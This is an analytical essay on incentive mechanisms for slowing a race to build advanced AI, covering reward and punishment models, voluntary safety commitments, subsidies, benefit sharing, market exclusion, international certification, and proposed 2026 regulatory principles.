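In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) added rewards and punishments to their earlier model of a race between safe and unsafe developers. In that model, unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and developers face a dilemma when the risk of disaster is between 33 and 78 percent. In the new version, a safe developer can speed up a rival that was safe in the previous round, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff, or slow down one that was unsafe, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to work with it. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

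Rewards help only if they add more speed than they cost. A rewarding developer has the advantage over an unsafe one if the risk of disaster is above

1 − (1 + b − c)/(3s),

where b is the speed that the reward adds, c is the speed it costs the giver, and s is the speed of unsafe work. If b and c are equal, the threshold is 78 percent, the same as without rewards. If a reward adds 3 and costs 1.5, it falls to 44 percent.

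Developers who give rewards nevertheless remain rare, because they lose out to safe developers who accept rewards and give none. They help mainly by displacing unsafe developers. Safe developers who give no rewards then displace the rewarding ones.

Punishment does not have this problem, because when everyone is safe there is nobody to punish, and developers who are willing to punish do as well as other safe developers. It also works when punishing a rival greatly slows the punisher. A developer willing to stop both itself and an unsafe rival has the advantage at any risk above 33 percent, because the rival cannot win the prize without finishing. In the range where developers face a dilemma, Han and colleagues found that punishment reduced unsafe work at least as much as rewards did, except where rewards slowed the giver substantially but sped up the recipient by much more.

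Punishment has a drawback when the risk is below 33 percent, because unsafe work then makes developers as a group better off. Punishment that is effective and places little burden on the punisher suppresses much of this work, while rewards do not. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and that punishment is more effective when the risk is known to be high. As in the earlier model, however, they count only the developers' own gains and losses.

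The rewards in this model also come from competitors, who slow themselves down by giving them. The main weakness of rewards in the model is therefore that a developer that gives them can lose the race to one that gives nothing. This weakness does not apply to public subsidies, because a government that pays for them from taxes cannot lose the race in this way.

### Penalties for those who break a promise

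A later model avoids punishing useful risk-taking by making the rules voluntary. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022), two developers decide before the race whether to promise to be safe. The agreement takes effect only if both sign. A developer that refuses can cut corners without punishment, but if it signs and then cuts corners, its partner or an institution such as the European Union slows it down.

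In the earlier model, developers do better by signing if the risk of disaster is high enough. Leaving out the model's smaller payments, two safe developers get 50 each per round, and two unsafe ones get 75 × (1 − p) each, where p is the risk of disaster. Signatories are safe with each other but race against anyone who refuses, so a developer that refuses always ends up racing. Each developer in a race gets 30 per round if the risk is 60 percent, which makes signing better, but 60 if the risk is 20 percent, which makes refusing better.

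The penalty is still necessary because developers could otherwise gain by signing and then cutting corners. At a risk of 60 percent, a developer that did this would get 60 if its partner stayed safe, compared with 50 for keeping its word. When Han and colleagues made punishment less efficient, some developers signed and cheated. Unlike a rule that punishes all unsafe work, the voluntary system left low-risk innovation alone. It also led to less unsafe work than such a rule in much of the dilemma range, especially when punishment was not very efficient.

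In effect, the reward for signing is the other side's restraint, which costs no money. The arrangement depends on someone being able to detect broken promises, and on signatories being willing to race against those who refuse to sign. It is also less reassuring when the public bears most of the risk, because developers refuse to sign whenever racing benefits them both.

### What the proposals offer

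Actual proposals for rewards differ in who pays, what the recipient gets and what it has to do.

| Proposal | Who pays | What the recipient gets | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised computing power | a government or cloud company | cheaper use of chips | none in the published model, though a contract could require safety work |
| Public procurement | taxpayers | government contracts | passing a safety audit |
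| Liability protection | people harmed in accidents | fewer or smaller lawsuits | passing a safety audit |
| OpenAI's assist clause | OpenAI | a competitor's withdrawal and help | being close to AGI and careful |
| Windfall Clause | the company that wins | a share of enormous profits, for society | none for recipients; companies promise in advance |
| Matchmaker | the companies that cooperate | brokered deals with rivals | paying a fee that funds safety research |
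| Knowledge sharing | the leading state | the leader's older discoveries | giving up the race for the most powerful AI |
| Benefit sharing | leading states and companies | computing power, AI services or money | joining an agreement on safety |

### Subsidies, contracts and legal protection

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask how the price of computing power affects safety. Developers in their model buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning but can make its system harder to keep safe.

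Cheaper computing power for everyone can therefore make AI safer or more dangerous. Suppose that performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them, but that each 1 percent gain in performance also lowers safety by 1.5 percent. A developer that doubles its computing power for both then lowers its odds of avoiding disaster by 16 percent. If each 1 percent gain in performance lowers safety by only 0.5 percent, the same doubling raises the odds by 19 percent.

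A large enough subsidy to a single developer reduces the risk of disaster almost to zero, because rivals can hardly compete and the recipient can afford to spend heavily on safety. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk if better performance makes safety much harder to achieve. In many of the cases that Jensen and colleagues tested, it was better to subsidise the developer that feared disaster less than the more cautious one. Subsidising the cautious developer led its rival to cut corners to keep up, and the cautious developer could not always make up for the lost safety.

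Jensen and colleagues tested these claims numerically at many points but did not prove them. The result for very large subsidies also assumes that developers want better performance only because it helps them win. A developer that valued more capable AI for its own sake would spend part of the subsidy on going faster. A government that followed the advice would also have to pay one company enough to leave the others with no real chance of winning, which is closer to choosing a winner than to rewarding restraint. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that give developers a discount in return for a promised level of safety.

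Governments could use public procurement to reward cooperation by buying AI only from developers that pass an independent safety audit. This would add little to a government's spending, since it needs to buy AI anyway. But its influence over a developer is limited by its share of that developer's sales.

Protection from lawsuits costs the treasury nothing, but it removes a reason to be careful. In the running example, racing alone is attractive up to a risk of 13 percent if the racer loses 10 in a disaster. If a careless developer passed the audit and legal protection cut its loss to 5, racing would stay attractive up to a risk of 20 percent. Liability protection therefore needs a better audit than procurement does.

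### Helping a rival or sharing the winnings

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI left the details to individual agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

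The promise could benefit OpenAI as well as the leader. In the example from *Racing to the Precipice*, both teams do better if the trailing team withdraws, because the leader can then take full safety precautions without risking its lead.

But the leader has to believe the promise before it decides how much care to take, and the charter leaves OpenAI to judge which projects qualify. One company's withdrawal also achieves little if a third developer is just as close behind. Since the lead changes so often, several companies would have to make the same promise and agree on who was ahead.

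The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would make winning the race less valuable without ending it. Companies would promise to give away a large part of their profits if AI ever made those profits enormous. A company that thinks such profits are unlikely gives up little by signing.

The clause's effect on the race depends partly on who receives the money. In the earlier example based on the RAND model, acceleration is worth a quarter of the difference between coming first (100) and coming second (20), or 20. If the winner gave 20 to charity, this would fall to 15. If it gave 20 to the loser, it would fall to 10, because the transfer would lower the winner's payoff and raise the loser's. A clause that benefits society at large is fairer to the public, but it weakens the incentive to accelerate by less than an equal payment to the losing competitor would.

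### A broker between competitors

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a reward that the racers would fund themselves. The preprint builds on Tan's model, in which developers decide when to launch a dangerous technology. Suppose that finishing the technology costs 1, that it has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and that a disaster costs every developer 10. If the winner takes everything, being first is better than being second once the technology is worth more than 1.25, but the winner expects a profit only if it is worth more than 3.75. Between these values, which Tan calls the "Suicide Region", each developer rushes to be first even though the winner expects a net loss.

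Under Tan's formulas, this region disappears in the example if the loser receives 40 percent of the technology's value, or if the loser receives only 25 percent but the technology is 95 percent safe. Kapelko's proposal works mainly by improving safety.

A neutral broker would find deals that benefit two developers, such as sharing computing power, data or discoveries that do not directly affect their competition. It would charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Because the deals would make AI arrive sooner, the fee would be Pigouvian, meaning equal to the harm each deal is expected to do to others.

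Developers would join only if the broker saved them more in negotiation and checking than it charged. They would also have to resist dealing directly once they had met. Suppose each developer gains 10 from a deal, pays 4 in fees and expects one deal per period. A developer that bypasses the broker saves 4, but the broker then excludes it from future deals worth 6 each. If the developer values each period at 90 percent of the one before, those deals are worth 54 in total. If it values each period at less than 40 percent of the one before, it gains more by cheating. Developers who thought AGI was about to arrive might well discount the future that heavily.

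The proposal has two larger weaknesses. First, Kapelko shows that if too much of the funded research also makes AI more capable, arranging more deals cannot make the scheme work. Safety research often has this side effect, so the broker would need to measure it for every grant. Second, the correct fee rises in proportion to the damage a disaster would do. Kapelko expects the gains from cooperation to exceed any reasonable fee, but by the paper's formulas, a severe enough disaster would require a fee higher than the deal is worth, so nobody would sign. Charging less would bring in money for safety research, but each deal would add more danger than its fee could offset.

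### Sharing knowledge with the state behind

Rewards between states raise the same difficulty with debts, but there is no court to enforce them. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Stafford and Trager (2022) look for a bargain that both states would keep without a court. They take their idea from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that gave up nuclear weapons gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

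In their model, two states do research that gradually improves their AI. Any discovery may be the breakthrough that gives its owner a lasting advantage, but neither state knows in advance which one. Research also causes occasional accidents that harm both. Under the bargain, the state that is behind stops its research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the other state one older discovery that it has already tested, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the bargain, both go back to racing.

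The laggard gets steady progress without paying for research, and the leader no longer has to worry about being overtaken. Both suffer fewer accidents, since only one of them is experimenting. In one example, the bargain works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it has too good a chance of winning to drop out. If it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to keep its discoveries and race.

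Lowering the stakes can destroy the bargain. When Stafford and Trager made losing the race only a quarter as bad in the same example, the laggard was willing to give up at any distance, but the leader would no longer share at any distance, because it had too little to fear from a race.

Paying a laggard to stop its research can be less reliable than sharing knowledge with it. A laggard that takes the money falls further behind with every discovery the leader makes, until it no longer threatens anyone and the leader can stop paying. If the laggard foresees this, it goes back to racing while it still has a chance. The leader foresees that too and stops paying even earlier. By the same reasoning, each side would quit earlier still, so the bargain fails from the start. This happens when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably a long way off. In other cases cash works, including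 some where sharing knowledge does not.

The bargain can still work with some secrecy. Even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing forbidden research, the laggard may gain nothing by cheating when the breakthrough is distant or accidents would do serious harm, because it receives the leader's older discoveries anyway. If the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, the leader can share one discovery on each of several fixed dates. This arrangement can fail if the leader is unlucky and has made too few discoveries to have one left to share.

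In these results, only the trailing side stops racing. The leader continues at full speed and reaches the breakthrough first, so the bargain removes a competitor but does not itself slow frontier development. Stafford and Trager argue that a leader without a rival would feel less pressure to neglect safety, though they do not model spending on safety.

An American promise to share older discoveries is also worth less to China, because Chinese developers already learn a great deal from American models through distillation and published research. They can obtain many of those discoveries without promising anything in return.

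### Sharing benefits more widely

Many international security agreements offer members benefits as a reason to join or stay, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). For AI, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of sharing. Countries could share the inputs to AI development, such as computing power, data and training for engineers. They could also share access to finished systems, or the income from AI, for example through cash, shares in AI companies or a global development fund.

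Dennis and colleagues see benefit sharing as a way to help poorer countries and make them less dependent on foreign technology, and also as a bargaining tool. Leading states could offer it to countries that adopt safety standards or agree not to pursue risky AI projects. If the promise is credible, a country may gain more from a secure share of the benefits than from a small chance of winning a race.

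Most of these recipients are not among the states now racing at the frontier. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) likewise presents benefit sharing as an incentive for states that are not at the frontier, though it notes that leading states might welcome the larger market for their products. Such rewards could discourage other states from joining the race and bring more countries into an agreement, but they do little to change the choice facing the United States and China.

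The sums offered have also been small. The American Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, which Dennis and colleagues cite, pledged $100 million for training and access in developing countries, which is less than 1 percent of what Microsoft has invested in OpenAI.

### Rewards that speed up the recipient

Money, chips and knowledge can all help a recipient build more capable AI. In Han and colleagues' model of rewards, this help does no harm, because safe developers never cause a disaster, however fast they work. In practice, a developer that passes an audit may still build dangerous AI, and a reward would help it do so sooner.

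A reward can also make other racers less careful. In the example from *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader that gave away half its lead to reward a rival would halve its own safety if the rival kept competing. Dennis and colleagues warn that shared technology could draw a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of, and they recommend monitoring how recipients develop AI.

One answer is to share access to AI systems without handing over the models. A country can use a system through an application programming interface (API), which lets its software send requests and receive answers while the model stays on the provider's computers. The provider can watch for misuse and withdraw access if the recipient breaks its promise. Recipients can still gain some capability by training their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation, so providers would have to limit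 or monitor heavy use.

Other benefits carry less risk. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with basic digital infrastructure and with AI applications for development goals such as reducing poverty. They also point out that the United States shares data on objects in orbit with other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions. Each side is safer if its rival uses methods for preventing AI accidents, so governments could share these too, as long as the methods do not also reveal how to build more capable models.

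### Racing in order to be paid

If only racers receive rewards for stopping, a party has a reason to start racing. In Stafford and Trager's example, the leader shares its discoveries with a state two steps behind but not with one three steps behind. They take the starting gap as given, but if the state three steps behind could choose, it would want to catch up by one step before negotiating. It would also have a reason to exaggerate its progress.

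Companies could do the same with subsidies. A developer that expected payment for each dangerous project it cancelled could announce projects it never meant to finish.

Paying everyone who meets a fixed standard, whether or not they were racing before, removes the temptation to start racing in order to be paid to stop. For example, if companies must pass a safety audit to win government contracts, they gain nothing by having been careless last year. Paying states this way is more expensive. If two states are racing and eight others could start, paying all ten states 2.1 each for restraint costs 21, compared with 4.2 for paying only the two that are racing. The organisers could pay less to states with little chance of winning the race, but they would then be rewarding capability again.

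### Winners who break their promises

Many of these rewards are due after someone has won, when the winner least needs the loser's cooperation. A party that doubts the promise will discount it. For example, if a state thinks its rival has a 50% chance of paying, a promise of 2.1 is worth 1.05, and the promised payment must be above 4 to have the same effect as a certain payment above 2.

For companies, contracts can help. Han and colleagues note that the Windfall Clause would need substantial legal infrastructure, but a court can at least order a company to pay. Shares handed over in advance would be stronger, because the recipient would own part of the winner before anyone knew which company would win. Both methods depend on a government able and willing to enforce the law against a company that may have become extremely powerful.

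States can reward cooperation in stages while the race is still open. In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the leader does this by sharing knowledge, which also keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader stops. This protection ends with the breakthrough, after which the leader has nothing more to fear. In the model, the leader does not even share the discovery it owes for that final step.

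This conflicts with the safer form of sharing, which is to provide only services through an API. A state that receives only services does not learn how to build the models, so it falls further behind, like a state that receives cash. Because the leader can later switch the services off without risking a race, they are safer to give but a weaker guarantee for the country that gave up its own research. Dennis and colleagues point out that a country that had planned around such benefits could end up more dependent and vulnerable than before.

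### When the prize is dominance

The payment needed to stop a state from racing grows with the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff is 20 instead of 5 in the running example, a state will hold back only for a payment above 17. Payments to both states would total more than 34, but mutual restraint is worth only 6 to them combined. An outsider is unlikely to have that much to give, since a state with a decisive advantage would have a lead over the outsider too.

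Leaving aside the risk of disaster, both states would do better if one won and shared the gains. If the winner kept 12 and gave the other 8, both would have far more than the 3 they each get from mutual restraint. The Windfall Clause and the exchange of knowledge for restraint rely on similar reasoning. But the more powerful the winner is, the harder it is for anyone to make it share.

A penalty has to grow by as much as a reward does, so the size of the prize is not in principle a reason to prefer threats to rewards. Unlike offering the rewards, threatening a penalty of 17 doesn't require anyone to find 34 in advance, although few countries could inflict such a penalty on a superpower.

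Money may also be the wrong kind of reward for a state that fears domination, because a dominant rival could take it back. Dennis and colleagues suggest that if the United States gained an overwhelming lead, it might share benefits with competitors to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. Such reassurance reduces the gain from racing by making second place less bad, even if it is worth less than winning. It would be most useful before either side had such a lead, when the United States could still ask China for the same assurance.

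## Excluding defectors from markets

In the running example without a risk of disaster, a penalty above 2 on any state that races makes restraint the better choice. One way to impose such a penalty is market exclusion, in which one or more governments forbid a defector to sell some or all of its products to their citizens and businesses.

Unlike exclusion, a fine lets the defector keep selling after paying a set sum, so a rich developer can treat it as a business expense. *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022) makes the same distinction between a fixed penalty and the loss of all benefit. A tariff also leaves the market open but makes the defector's goods more expensive, so it amounts to exclusion only if it is so high that nobody buys them. In a boycott, customers decide for themselves not to buy, and those who disagree can keep buying.

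### When the threat deters

A defector loses the market only if someone catches it. Exclusion therefore deters if

chance of detection × value of the lost market > gain from defecting.

The value of the market is the profit the defector would have made there. The gain is whatever else it gets by defecting.

Suppose a developer would gain 30 by breaking an agreement on restraint, and would lose access to a market worth 50 if caught. With a 70 percent chance of detection, its expected loss from defecting is 35, so it keeps the agreement. If a third of the market would stay open to it even after detection, the expected loss falls to about 23, so it defects.

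| Share of the market that closes | Chance of detection | Expected loss | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 70% | 35 | keeps the agreement |
| two thirds | 70% | 23 | defects |
| all | 50% | 25 | defects |
| two thirds | 95% | 32 | keeps the agreement |

If governments close the whole market to defectors, the chance of detection must be more than 60 percent. If a third of the market stays open, the required chance rises to 90 percent. At a 70 percent chance of detection, governments can leave at most about 14 percent of the market open.

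The developer also has to believe the threat. If it thinks governments would act on only 80 percent of the cases they discover, its expected loss falls from 35 to 28, and it defects. Such doubts are reasonable, because closing a market to a developer also hurts the people who wanted to buy its products.

### Why exclusion can succeed where punishment fails

Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, compared exclusion with punishment that lowers the punisher's own payoff. In their main example, five players each decide whether to pay 1 into a pot. The pot triples, and all five share it equally. If everyone pays, each makes a profit of 2. A player who pays nothing while the other four pay gets 2.4, so each is tempted to free-ride. If nobody pays, everyone gets 0.

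If some players can pay to fine free-riders, a lone punisher among four free-riders gets back only 0.6 of the 1 it contributed and also pays for the fines. Most free-riders in the wider population never meet a punisher and still get 0, which is more than the punisher gets, so punishment can't spread when it is rare. Where it is already common, it tends to decay, because players who contribute but don't punish avoid the expense and slowly replace the punishers.

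Exclusion solves the first problem. A lone excluder among four free-riders contributes 1, shuts the others out and keeps the whole pot of 3. Its profit is 2 minus the cost of excluding four players, so it does better than the free-riders, who get nothing, if excluding each one costs less than 0.5.

Exclusion also holds up better once it is established. By Sasaki and Uchida's formulas, when only 5 percent of the population are excluders, a free-rider already does worse than a contributor, with an expected payoff of about 1.95 compared with 2. Contributors who never exclude anyone can still undermine the system, but more slowly, because they often end up in a group with a free-rider and no excluder, while an excluder always gets a full share. If excluding costs 0.03 per free-rider, excluders do better than these contributors until excluders make up about 63 percent of the population, as long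 as a few free-riders keep appearing.

Sasaki and Uchida acknowledge that these results depend on cheap detection. If excluders have to pay to monitor everyone, contributors who don't monitor do better, and full cooperation is no longer stable. Larger groups are also harder to protect, because the most that a lone excluder can afford to spend on each free-rider falls from 0.5 with five players to about 0.22 with ten. Sasaki and Uchida also think that players who can detect ostracism and cooperate only under certain conditions are likely to evolve, which would make free-riders harder and more expensive to find and exclude.

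A more basic difference between this model and world markets is that one excluder in the model shuts a free-rider out of the whole pot, while one country can close only its own market. The gains from exclusion also go to different people. When a country bars a careless developer, competing developers pick up that developer's customers, which gives them a reason to support exclusion even when it is unfair. The customers lose a product they preferred.

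### Climate clubs

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, applied similar reasoning to states. A country pays the full cost of cutting its carbon emissions, but most of the benefit goes to other countries. In his basic model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to its share of the world economy times the worldwide damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. Ten countries with equal economies would each set a tenth of the price that is best for all ten. With real economies, which differ in size, the average carbon price is about 12 percent of the best price.

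A treaty without penalties hardly improves on this. Suppose that each unit of emissions any country cuts is worth 1 to every country, and that a country pays a²/2 to cut a units. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit. If four countries form a coalition and do what is best for the four of them, each cuts 4 units, gaining 16 at a cost of 8, for a net benefit of 8. If one of them leaves, the other three cut 3 units each. The country that left gets 9 from their cuts and a net 0.5 from its own, so it ends up with 9.5 instead of 8. In this model, only coalitions of two or three countries are stable, which Nordhaus calls the "small coalition paradox".

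Nordhaus proposes a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price, for instance $25 a ton, and choose their own ways to reach it. Members charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of the emissions from producing them. Nordhaus calls the tariff an external penalty because it uses a trading relationship unrelated to the climate. Earlier treaties have also restricted trade with non-members, notably the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals.

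The penalty has to outweigh what a country gains by staying out, and this gain grows quickly as the club requires larger cuts. In the simple example, a country is better off outside a club of ten by 2 if each member must cut 3 units, and by 40.5 if each must cut 10, which would be best for the group as a whole.

Nordhaus found a similar pattern in a model based on real economies. Without penalties, the only stable coalitions made minimal cuts. With a fairly low tariff, participation was high as long as the required carbon price was at most $50 a ton. Peterson's *Climate Club*, a policy proposal based on this work, gives the tariff as 4 percent and reports that deeper cuts would require cheaper technology. The club is hypothetical, and Nordhaus describes it as a blueprint that could never be realised in its pure form.

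An AI club could use the same kind of tariff, which would apply to all of a state's exports to the club instead of only its sales of AI. But the penalty would be small. If a country's sales to the club equal 20 percent of its national income, and its exporters absorb the entire 4 percent tariff, it loses 0.8 percent of its income. That may be enough to make a moderate carbon price worthwhile, but it would do little to deter a state that hopes to gain a decisive advantage from AI.

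Another difference is that the temptation to defect in a race depends on what rivals do. In the simple climate example, a country saves the same amount by staying out whether or not others meet the target. In the running example, a state gains 2 by racing if its rival holds back, but only 1 if its rival races too. So the better an AI club works, the more an outsider gains by racing. Nordhaus also assumes that countries maximise their economic welfare, which a state that wants dominance may not do.

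### Certifying countries

The most detailed plan for applying market exclusion to AI comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, while each government regulated its own companies. The scheme has five steps:

1. Governments agree on minimum safety standards and write them into national law.
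2. The organisation examines each country's rules and enforcement, and certifies the country if they are good enough.
3. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
4. They can also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs for AI to uncertified countries.
5. After some lead time, a country has to apply these trade restrictions itself to keep its certificate.

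The standards could require three kinds of licence. Developers would need one for each model trained with more than a set amount of computation, for which Trager and colleagues give 10²⁴ operations as an example. Companies that train such models would also need a general licence, based on their security and past compliance. Data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would need a licence too, and could not serve unlicensed companies or projects. A defector would therefore lose access to data centres for training its models, as well as to markets for selling them.

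Trager and colleagues want the import ban to cover products developed with uncertified AI, as well as AI products themselves. A carmaker that designed an engine with an uncertified model could therefore lose its export markets, which gives ordinary manufacturers a reason to press their government to join. The ban would be difficult to enforce, because a customs officer cannot tell by inspecting an engine whether an uncertified model was used to design it.

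The fifth step is meant to stop governments from leaving punishment to others, since each would normally prefer that someone else bear the cost of cutting off a defector. A country that keeps trading with the defector loses its own certificate. Trager and colleagues argue that this makes enforcement the default, and governments would have to organise to avoid it. They point out that requiring enforcement in national law has worked well in parts of maritime regulation.

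This strength could become a weakness if an important country left. In the earlier example, exclusion fails once more than 14 percent of the market is open to the defector. If a country with a fifth of the market withdrew, a defector's expected loss would fall from 35 to 28, less than its gain of 30. The other members would still be paying to enforce a ban that no longer deterred anyone, so they would have reason to leave too. Trager and colleagues warn that losing any of a few key markets could start such a cascade. The remaining members might settle for a weaker agreement that only asks them to restrict trade.

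Market exclusion is hard to start because two or three small countries could not close enough of the market to deter a frontier developer. Trager and colleagues still think that a small founding group may be the only realistic beginning. To help members, they suggest that the organisation could monitor companies for governments that lack their own experts. The most advanced states could have their own regulators carry out inspections, which would protect their companies' secrets from rivals.

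Great powers may still refuse to join. Trager and colleagues see less common interest among them in AI than in aviation and nuclear power, where they broadly agree on what they want from international rules. The plan also covers only civilian AI, on the grounds that companies do most frontier development and that military agreements will take longer. If a government moved its most dangerous project into its armed forces, the plan would not cover that project.

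### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Union can already exclude a model from its market. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can require a developer to correct a violation, fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission does not appear to have ordered a frontier model off the market.

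Withdrawal could be a much heavier penalty than the fine. A company that makes 20 percent of its sales in Europe would lose that share of its turnover each year if the Commission excluded all its models, although it would also save the cost of serving those customers. The power can deter developers even if it is never used, provided they believe the Commission would use it. They might doubt this if many European businesses already depend on the model.

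The power also depends on a developer offering its model in Europe. A company could sell Europeans an older, safer model while using a more dangerous one for AI research in California. European regulators would then have little control over that research, which is the activity that matters most in a race.

### Permission to train and release

American proposals would intervene earlier. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment, incident reporting and tests before deployment (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026). On 30 November, Amodei published five principles for legislation on models at or near the frontier. The table is based on the summary in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

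| Principle | What the law would require or allow |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Developers assess risks before training a new frontier model, before using it internally and before releasing it, and disclose serious incidents. |
| Testing and auditing | A government agency or an approved third party tests models. Authorities can block the training, internal use or release of a model whose risks are unacceptable. |
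| Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators get access close to that of employees, so that they can check how safety measures work in practice. |
| Waiting period | Developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. The regulator can extend the wait. |
| Standards tied to capability | Authorities can stop the training or deployment of a model that reaches a set level of capability without matching safety and security. |

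The tests would focus on biological and cyber threats, loss of control and national security, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they followed the rules.

The powers over training and internal use go further than market exclusion. A sales ban affects a developer only when it has something to sell. Under Amodei's principles, a regulator could also stop a company from keeping a dangerous model for its own research, which is how a developer would probably try to gain a decisive advantage.

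If the same national law bound every American developer, a cautious company would no longer lose customers to a careless American rival.

OpenAI made a similar argument on the same day. As quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, it called shared safety standards essential for continuing progress without putting more cautious developers at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI proposed that developers accept limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, which could rise as safety methods improved. It also proposed that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

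OpenAI would base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing. A regulator could use perplexity to decide when to demand this evidence, but would need other tests to judge it.

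Amodei's plan has this problem too. Suppose a developer saves 30 by neglecting safety work on a model whose release is worth 50. If auditors recognise a dangerous model only 40 percent of the time, the developer expects to lose 20, which is less than it saves, so it takes the chance. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think that nobody can yet reliably judge how dangerous a model will become. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, they warn that approving individual models could let companies continue dangerous work with official endorsement.

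Mowshowitz, on thezvi, supports audits but doubts that the law could specify a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. He notes that Anthropic itself wrote a safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53, separate from the policy it actually follows.

Other critics object to the pace or question Anthropic's motives. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in the principles would prevent AI progress from speeding up dramatically. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with much of the essay but says Anthropic has backed just one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, the draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only if they posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong legislation, though he says the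 company could easily prove him wrong by supporting a bill that follows the essay.

Congress may soon test that prediction. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and their leaders have called for AI legislation (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could resist a bill. A competing proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal rules exist.

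Any of these laws would leave developers in China free to continue training. The United States could bar their models from the American market but could not order the developers to stop. Amodei relies on chip export controls to hold them back.

### A developer that no longer needs customers

The deterrence condition assumes that a defector will still want the market after defecting, but a developer that expects a decisive advantage may not. If its gain from racing were 300 instead of 30, even the certain loss of a market worth 50 would not deter it. It might also expect to force the market open again once it had won.

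A short race weakens the threat of exclusion even if the prize is modest. Suppose the market is worth 10 a year for five years, or 50 in total. A developer that expects no one to be able to punish it after two years has only 20 to lose. With a 70 percent chance of detection, its expected loss is 14, well below the gain of 30 from defecting.

Exclusion could still slow such a developer by cutting off its funding. Companies pay for training with income from customers and money from investors who expect that income to grow. A company that had lost its main markets would struggle to raise sums like the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in November 2026.

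This pressure takes time to work, however, and a well-funded company can survive for a while without selling its best model. Anthropic, for example, held back Mythos for about four months that year. Governments are even less vulnerable to the pressure because they can pay for a project with taxes. Market exclusion is therefore better suited to companies that race for profit than to states that race for security or dominance.

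### Models that cross borders without a sale

Some developers publish their models for anyone to download and run, as DeepSeek did with R1. No shipment crosses a border, and the developer may never learn who its users are. Governments can ban businesses from using the model, and large companies with lawyers and auditors will probably obey. Governments have much less control over individuals and small groups, who can keep a copy on their own computers.

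A developer that gives its model away also has less to lose from exclusion. If it earns only 10 from foreign customers, for instance by running the model for them, losing that income cannot outweigh a gain of 30 from defecting, however reliable detection is. Its main rewards may come from investors, its own government or the prestige of a widely used model.

Trager and colleagues' import ban would have more effect against a free model than a ban on selling AI. A manufacturer that used a free model from an uncertified country to design its products could not export them to certified countries, so it would have reason to choose another model. But the ban would penalise the manufacturer, and it would deter the model's developer only if the developer cared about losing such users.

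### Home markets and willing buyers

Market exclusion is less of a deterrent to a developer with a large home market. If a developer makes two thirds of its profits at home, other countries can take away at most a third of them. In the running example, it would lose about 17 but gain 30 by defecting, so even certain detection would not deter it. Its own government could close the home market too, but has no reason to if it wants to win the race.

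Market exclusion has a serious limit as a penalty between the United States and China, the two states racing hardest. Both are huge markets, but neither can threaten the other with a loss it has already imposed. To use access to American customers as a penalty, Washington would first have to give Chinese developers meaningful access to the market, then promise to let them keep it as long as they held back. Concerns about spying and dependence would make it hard to win domestic support for such an offer.

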